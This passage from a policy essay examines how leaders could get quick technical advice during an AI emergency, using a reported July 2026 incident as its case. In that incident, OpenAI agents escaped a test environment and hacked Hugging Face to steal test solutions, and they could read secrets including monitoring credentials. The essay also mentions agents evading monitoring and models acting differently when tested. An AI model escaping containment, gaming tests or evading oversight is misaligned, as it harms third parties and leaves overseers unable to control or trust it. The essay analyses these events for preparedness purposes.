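Testers can run many attempts side by side, so the time each attempt takes matters more than the number of attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. If the range was ready, a prime minister who asked about that model in the morning could have had a "yes" by mid-afternoon. GPT-6 Astra would have been harder to judge. Half of its successful runs took about 43 hours or more, so a test that stopped after a day might have ended with few successes or none. A leader told that the model had not got in could easily have concluded that it was unable to.

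All this assumes that a suitable test exists. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. They now succeed every time, so AISI cannot use the range to find out how much more they can do. If a prime minister asked a question that nobody had prepared for, such as whether a developer had regained control of its own agents, AISI could offer an informed opinion within a day but probably not a measurement.

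### Money, leaders and publication

| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Leadership in November 2026 | An acting director with another full job | Two directors |
| Publication | Stopped by August | Continuing |
| Parent | Commerce Department | Science department |
| Known route to the leader | Commerce secretary; informally, a White House office | Ministers; at least one direct letter |

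The budget comparison comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. It describes CAISSI as tiny and says people have been leaving, but gives no staff numbers. AISI is large enough to have separate teams for cyber testing and for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The computing is cheap, since all 23 successful runs on Zero Energy would come to about $7,000 at the median costs. A testing body presumably spends most of its money on people who can build a good range and understand what a model did in it. AI companies also want to hire these people.

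CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as acting director since then. An acting director can still brief a president well, but a centre that keeps changing its head will find it harder to get leaders to act on its advice, because they won't know the person giving it. Thornburgh refused to evacuate people around Three Mile Island largely because he had never heard of the official who recommended it.

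In August members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. It may still be sending its findings to officials, and some findings would be dangerous to publish because they describe how to get around a model's safeguards. But without published reports, other experts can't catch CAISSI's mistakes, and outsiders can't judge whether it could answer a president within a day. The best evidence of its speed is from June, when it spent about two weeks helping to decide whether Anthropic's new safeguards were good enough. What it told officials on the first day, if anything, is not public.

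AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute, which opened in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. AISI has also published unfavourable findings about developers' models. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. This is only one case, and a company with more to hide might withhold its next model.

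AISI also has direct access to the prime minister, at least formally. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. Burnham called the same day for nations to agree that humans must always control AI, so the letter was probably meant for the public as well as for him. It does not show whether de Zoete could reach Burnham by telephone at any hour.

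Britain has its own problem with conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government had made. Clifford no longer holds the advisory post, so the immediate risk is to ARIA's decisions more than to Burnham's. But current advisers may notice where their predecessors go to work and soften their advice about companies that might hire them.

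### Moving the testers closer to the president

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information, Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help run CAISSI. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

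By November the arrangement seemed looser. Two former officials told the Associated Press that people at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear whether the three officials had moved by then. Jay Clayton, who has been filling in since Cairncross left, may have taken over Cairncross's share of the supervision.

Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's work, or that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the move think being near Trump could bring the centre more attention, and perhaps more money.

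CAISI's testers could use a direct line to the White House like the one Harold Denton had at Three Mile Island, which kept other officials from garbling his reports. But Denton worked for a president who had not publicly committed himself to an answer. Trump wants American companies to stay ahead of China, so a tester in the White House would know which result was welcome, and that could influence the findings without anyone ordering a change. Freedman's account of Britain in early 2020 suggests that people ask fewer questions about good news.

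The informality seems to be a bigger problem than the closeness. If a formal rule required every serious finding to go to both the president and the commerce secretary, each could notice when the other had received a milder version. Losing three senior people would also hurt a centre this small, especially while it has no permanent director. The White House could get most of the benefit by moving only one of them to brief the president, leaving the other two to work on the tests, and letting the centre publish again.

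### A task force, a report and a Cabinet committee

On 4 October Trump assigned Clayton's Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among the force's members Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force was to report to Trump and Wiles, whose place Miller has presumably taken.

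The force has 120 days to do its work, ending on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Kupor told Curi that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, and that he would start by consulting industries such as energy and finance. This timetable is for making policy. In an emergency, Clayton could certainly reach the president within a day and ask the intelligence agencies what foreign hackers were doing, but he would still have to call CAISI, the NSA or the developer for a judgment about a model's behaviour.

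Its members also disagree about oversight. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Michael and Sacks fear that it would slow development or reduce competition. In July 1986, Gorbachev learned a good deal from two ministries with opposing interests, both of which had engineers who knew the reactor. The dispute in Washington, by contrast, is mostly about regulation, and Trump could follow it closely without learning whether a particular model was dangerous.

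The administration has also asked companies to do much of the checking themselves. In September Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Kupor and other officials think outside audits and direct reports to company boards would give companies strong legal reasons to be honest, because securities law punishes them for misleading investors. This could work for slow problems, but it does little to help a president on the first evening of a crisis, when the board may know no more than he does. Officials have also not said how they will check that companies keep to the pact.

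Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The White House mentioned the report in a statement to the Associated Press in November, but its due date and most other details are not public. Although a written report can't be produced overnight to address a new question, this one could help if the council settled some definitions in advance, such as how badly a model's safeguards would have to fail before officials considered a shutdown.

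In Britain, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which his office announced on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, already attends Cabinet. With the prime minister as chair, the committee can make decisions on the spot, which the Super Intelligence Force cannot do without going to Trump. Its technical advice will depend on who else attends. There is no public evidence yet on whether AISI's directors will attend, or whether the committee would meet at short notice or leave an emergency to COBR. If AISI had to send its findings through officials, Burnham might hear the conclusions from people who had not done the work, as Johnson did in March 2020.

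### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside testers now have much better access than a government body usually gets. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

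OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication. Even a few weeks' delay would matter a great deal if the finding was that a model already in public use had a serious flaw.

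Some evidence suggests that this kind of access works. In October METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. The two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models. Testers without such access could hardly have discovered the gap in monitoring, because they would have seen only the finished model.

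These evaluators do not work for the developer, but they depend on it for their data and permission to stay. METR also works inside both companies, which lets its staff compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect what the public hears about each.

In a crisis, evaluators already working inside the company could probably give a leader a first answer faster than anyone except the developer's own staff. They would know which engineers to ask and where the logs were, much as Denton did after an afternoon at the plant. But the published terms cover reports, and neither company's announcement is known to give evaluators the right to brief a government privately. If Bessent or Burnham called METR about a model that was misbehaving that night, METR's staff might first have to ask the developer's lawyers what they were allowed to say.

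## Preparing technical advice for an AI emergency

In an AI emergency, a head of government would have hours or days to stop an AI system from causing serious harm. The closest real example so far is the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. It did little lasting damage, but for about a week OpenAI did not know that its own agents had carried out the attack.

### Who knew what in July 2026

OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment while the company was measuring how well they could hack with some of their safeguards switched off. They broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the test. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, which drew on Reuters' reporting. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not know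 whose agent it was.

Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI then found signs of the escape in its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI only then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Paganini (2026) reports in *Reuters* that the FBI had heard about the intrusion well before that.

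In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say how long that had taken. Two days later the White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to see officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department the following week (Axios, *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). OpenAI and independent firms published detailed reports on 26 August, but OpenAI still had not disclosed everything (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

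A leader who called only OpenAI on 14 July would probably have heard that nothing was wrong. Hugging Face's staff could have described the attack but could not have said who was behind it.

### Differences of degree and of kind

Much of this resembles earlier crises. TEPCO held most of the evidence at Fukushima, as an AI developer would today, but outsiders would depend much more on the developer. American aircraft could measure radiation around the plant without TEPCO's help, whereas no outsider can read a developer's logs without permission. The organisations that the agents enter also have their own records, which in July were the better source at first.

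The shortage of disinterested experts is also a matter of degree. A leader today is better off than Gorbachev, who had almost nobody to ask except the reactor's builders. Several companies now make similar AI models, and their engineers could often spot a weak explanation from the developer. But these companies compete with the developer, and their own models may have the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

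Expertise in AI goes out of date faster because the technology changes so quickly. The reactor at Chernobyl had the same flaw in 1986 as in 1983, so an engineer who had studied it in 1983 was still worth consulting three years later. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. An expert who last worked closely with frontier models a year ago may be wrong about what they can do now. Viruses also change during an epidemic, so this too is a difference of degree.

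Two differences seem to be differences in kind, not degree. One is that the technology can interfere with the investigation. OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. Even if the agents never used those credentials, investigators would have to ask whether the sensors were still reliable. A reactor accident can destroy a meter, but the reactor can't log in and change the reading. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Khrushchev's officers deceived American analysts, but no earlier leader had to consider that the machine itself might deceive them.

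AI systems can also be advisers. When OpenAI made contact, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack with help from a Chinese model that anyone can download, and was using AI models to reconstruct what had happened (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). The attacking agents had taken more than 17,000 separate actions, too many for a few people to read in an evening. A president's staff would face the same problem and would probably also use AI models to solve it.

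Heads of government who take advice from an AI model would need to know who built it. A model from the developer involved in the emergency may share the flaw that caused it. A model from another company is a better choice, but it may still make related mistakes because companies train their models on similar data and in similar ways. Ten copies of one model add little to the first because their advice isn't independent, just as 20 like-minded modellers can amount to only two independent opinions. A person can check some of the model's claims against the original logs, which takes much less time than reading all the logs.

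### Listing what a government must be able to do

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by ranking them by likelihood and impact. Britain's national assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, object that nobody can estimate the likelihood of AI emergencies well enough for this. Their alternative, published in August, is to work out what a government would need to do in many different emergencies and prepare whatever recurs. It has four steps:

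1. Build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. In each class, planners choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the 2³ = 8 combinations. This keeps them from writing the same story eight times.
2. List the government's possible capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models".
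3. Rate every capability in every scenario. Would it meet a need? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? Raters then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. Apply a decision rule, for example by choosing the capabilities that help in the most scenarios without doing serious harm.

A full version would cover 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate 13 capabilities, and judged that a government could improvise only one of them. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at the same time. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of those 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have all of them with probability

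$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

So a government could be well prepared in almost every respect and still usually fail.

The ability to mobilise institutions ranked near the top under most decision rules. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis, it qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a system's deployment. This makes sense, because bringing institutions together is useful in almost any emergency but is rarely enough to end one.

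These numbers are weak evidence. The researchers did the rating themselves, nobody rated a capability more than twice, and they call the results illustrative. Their two cheapest recommendations, which don't depend on the numbers, are that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check in advance which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators they could rely on. Britain has not yet decided which body should work out what capabilities departments need for AI.

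### Powers, triggers and deadlines

A lead institution also needs the power to obtain evidence. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". It proposed emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. It also called for companies to be required to report serious incidents and to take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

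The power to obtain information matters most for advice, because without it a prime minister's experts would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to send. The export controls of June 2026 did not give American officials a right to see test results. Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a government agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, and could then demand extensive access to the model to investigate the cause. This power is of little use unless the agency has staff who can interpret what it receives.

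Officials also need to know when to use these powers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. It defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Governments and companies do not agree on which capabilities could lead to it or on the best warning signs. The study recommends agreeing on a definition and detection criteria, setting and rehearsing escalation rules, and preparing containment measures that companies can apply quickly.

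China has gone further than most countries in writing down such rules. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases China already uses for other disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

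Severity levels address part of the gap that Somani and colleagues found, because a company and a ministry can both look up how serious an incident is. A familiar framework also spares officials from learning a new procedure during an emergency. But most of China's existing AI rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues want developers to test for specific dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to what they will do if they find them. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their proposal could prevent some emergencies, but it does not cover how technical advice would reach Xi Jinping during one.

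American and European reporting rules might be too slow for a crisis lasting hours:

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

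A developer could obey the last of these and still report after the emergency was over. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that reporting was not mandatory in the Hugging Face case. A shorter deadline would have had limited benefit, since OpenAI could report only what it knew.

Very strict reporting rules also have drawbacks. Apollo Research (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a narrow margin between missing threats and raising unnecessary alarms. Officials miss real attacks if the definition of an incident is too narrow, and waste time on trivial incidents if it is too wide. If the definition is complicated, staff will argue about whether it applies while the damage spreads.

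### Agreements and people arranged in advance

Countries have to do some of the preparation together, because AI agents can cross a border in seconds. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think that rivalry between the United States and China makes a global agreement on AI close to impossible in normal times, but that a crisis could briefly make one possible. Their paper for the British think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, therefore recommends drafting agreements now and keeping them ready.

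A ready-made agreement would have its scope and main obligations set in advance. It would be modular, so that governments could use the parts that fitted the crisis, and it would rely on existing enforcement bodies. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. A full draft existed years before governments were willing to sign. This is encouraging evidence that agreements can be drafted long before they are adopted, but the amendment was adopted at a diplomatic conference, not during an emergency that unfolded over a weekend.

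Their proposals about experts would help a leader sooner. They want experts in different countries to talk regularly, partly because such contacts were useful in 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world. They also propose that allied countries' AI institutes form joint rapid-response teams to help diagnose the problem. A British tester who already knew an American counterpart could ask within minutes whether the same model had misbehaved in the United States. The institutes would need formal crisis duties and the money to carry them out. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that emergency powers take effect automatically under conditions set beforehand, with courts and public scrutiny to prevent abuse.

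Similar ideas date back at least to 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues) proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, government inspectors based inside AI companies, and regular drills. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI partly fill the inspectors' role, but they answer to a nonprofit rather than a government. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* warns that most AI developers and safety experts are unfamiliar with the country's emergency managers and should not meet them for the first time in a crisis. It also warns that handling every AI incident as a cyberattack could bring in the wrong people.

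### A weekly council

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed that technical leaders from the main AI companies meet senior intelligence and security officials every week. They would review recent incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it was true.

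Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the main gaps in knowledge, and practical steps to reduce the risk. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this would need no new agency or law. CISA had already persuaded competing companies to share sensitive information about threats, though she admits the effort was imperfect.

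The council's main advantage is that its members would build a track record. If they wrote down a probability each week, the White House would know after six months whose warnings had been right, which Goldman thought was among the best evidence a non-specialist could have. Recording probabilities would be a small addition to Easterly's proposal, and it would offset a weakness in her question, because people who look for the most dangerous explanation every week will usually find one.

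Companies would be advising on their own incidents, and they might hesitate to describe a near miss in front of competitors. A second, private route to the responsible official would help with that hesitation. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced about six weeks after the article appeared, is quite different from Easterly's council. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA was absent from it.

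### Four rehearsals at RAND

In 2025, RAND simulated an AI emergency in four two-hour exercises held over two months (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Players took the roles of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players across the four sessions, 17 were current or former officials, seven of them senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

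In the first half of each exercise, the players faced a huge cyberattack that had hit vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue agents had done it, the players needed China's help to lock down networks, and a president could hardly pursue both responses at once. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres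 that the attacker might have compromised.

Players also noticed how little technical help the government could provide. Most AI specialists worked for companies, and officials would depend on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. Players wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar model quickly, but could not agree whether the government should develop its own or arrange to borrow the companies' staff. They also did not think the United States had a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

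The exercises are good evidence of what experienced people would ask for, but weaker evidence about advisory channels, because an expert briefed the players at the start of each half and the second briefing identified the culprit. In July 2026, that took about nine days from the start of the intrusion, and the developer had no reason to shift the blame to a foreign government. A harder exercise would give the players conflicting reports from the developer, its competitors and government testers, and make them choose before they knew which was right.

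### Seventy-two hours

Suppose that a developer's chief executive calls the head of government one evening to say that AI agents that thousands of businesses use for office work have entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The company has seen no damage so far and does not know why the agents did this. Based on the incidents and crises above, the table shows what five sources could plausibly tell the leader.

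| Source | Hour 1 | Hour 6 | Hour 24 | Hour 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which agents are involved and whether staff can stop them | A first count of affected systems, probably too low | A likely cause, with logs that others can check | A better count and a proposed fix |
| Rival company | Very little about this case | Early results of a search for the same behaviour in its own agents | Whether its own agents are doing it too | Informed criticism of the developer's explanation, if it has seen the logs |
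| One trusted expert | Good questions to ask | A first-hand account, if already at the company | Which of the developer's claims the logs support | A judgment on whether the fix is credible |
| Testing body | Earlier test results for the model | Perhaps a repeat of the behaviour in a simulation | How often it occurs under a few conditions | Whether the fix works in those tests |
| Standing committee | Nothing, because it has not met | A list of what nobody knows | The likely effects on hospitals, banks and other services | Options, with the committee's confidence in each |

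In the first hour, nearly all the information comes from the developer. The leader can still ask useful questions, such as when staff first noticed anything odd and which customers would suffer if all the agents stopped. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before July's intrusion, so the answer to the first question may be uncomfortable. The leader should also ask the developer to cut the agents off from outside systems and preserve its logs. Meanwhile, officials can call the organisations that the agents entered. None of the five sources in the table can replace these organisations, which can see what the agents did on their machines.

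By the sixth hour of an emergency, an expert's location matters more than their reputation, as it did with Harold Denton at Three Mile Island. The developer's first count of affected services will probably grow. For example, OpenAI's statement of 21 July described the intrusion at Hugging Face, and a week later the company added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services.

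The rival becomes more useful after a day because it can search its own records for similar behavior by its agents. If it finds any, stopping one company's agents will not be enough. The rival has a strong commercial reason to keep quiet about such a finding, but a government with legal power to obtain the information would not have to rely on its goodwill. The rival may still know little about the original attack. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, executives elsewhere in the industry were still demanding basic details and could only guess at the cause, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

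If the testing body's staff have not reproduced the behaviour by hour 24, they may have missed the conditions that cause it. The leader should ask how many ways they tried to reproduce it.

The committee is slow at first but could be the most useful of the five by the third day, when the leader has to decide whether to let the agents run again. That decision depends on both the fix and what businesses and hospitals are losing. The evidence will still be incomplete by then. The detailed reports on the Hugging Face incident, for example, took more than a month.

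### Acting before the check is finished

At hour 6 the leader might have to decide whether to order the developer to switch off every agent, although the testers need another day. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of a needless shutdown and *D* the harm of waiting if the danger is real. Shutting down has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pD*. Shutting down is the better choice when the first is smaller, which is the same as

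$$p > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

If a needless shutdown does 1 unit of harm and waiting through a real danger does 9, the leader should order a shutdown once the chance that the danger is real reaches 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, even though the alarm is probably false. At exactly 10%, nine out of ten shutdowns would turn out to be needless. A leader who plans to follow this rule should explain that beforehand, because after two false alarms people will call the shutdowns panic and companies may become slower to report problems.

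*D* covers only the extra harm done while the leader waits. If the testers need six hours instead of a day, and the agents could do only 1 unit of harm in that time, the threshold for a full shutdown rises to 50%. The threshold is lower for less disruptive measures. Cutting the agents off from outside systems for six hours might do only 0.1 units of harm, so its threshold would be 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. It therefore makes sense to look for a short, reversible step before debating a full shutdown.

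The rule is harder to use when the possible harm is enormous. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, *D* might be thousands of times larger than *C*, in which case almost any alarm would justify a shutdown. The House of Lords Library notes that experts also disagree about when, if ever, such a loss of control will become a significant risk. Whoever persuades the leader that *D* is enormous therefore largely determines the decision.

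Smaller biases matter too, and the simplest way to see how they combine is to rewrite the rule in odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{D}$$

Suppose the true figures are *p* = 20%, *C* = 1 and *D* = 9, so the leader should act. The developer loses money if its agents stop, so it might skew each figure by a factor of two in its own favour.

| What the leader hears | *p* | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
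| The true figures | 20% | 10% | Shut down |
| Odds of danger halved | 11% | 10% | Shut down |
| Cost of shutdown doubled | 20% | 18% | Shut down |
| Harm of waiting halved | 20% | 18% | Shut down |
| Odds halved and cost doubled | 11% | 18% | Wait |
| Cost doubled and harm halved | 20% | 31% | Wait |

No single error would change the decision, but any two of them together would. A rival that would gain from a shutdown could instead push the leader toward ordering one. If the true probability of danger were 5%, the leader should wait, but doubling the estimated probability and halving the estimated cost of a shutdown would make it look like the right choice. Security officials may also lean toward a shutdown, even with no commercial interest, because people will blame them for an attack they missed but not for a company's lost revenue.

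The leader can reduce this problem by asking different people for each number. Testers and the expert at the company can best estimate *p*. Customers know what a shutdown would cost them, and the organisations whose systems the agents entered can describe the harm they might do next. The developer knows something about all three, but it should not be the only source for more than one. Staff can then work out how wrong the figures would have to be to change the decision. In this example, the true odds of danger are 2.25 times the odds the rule requires, so the decision to shut down would stay the same if the combined error were smaller than a factor of 2.25.
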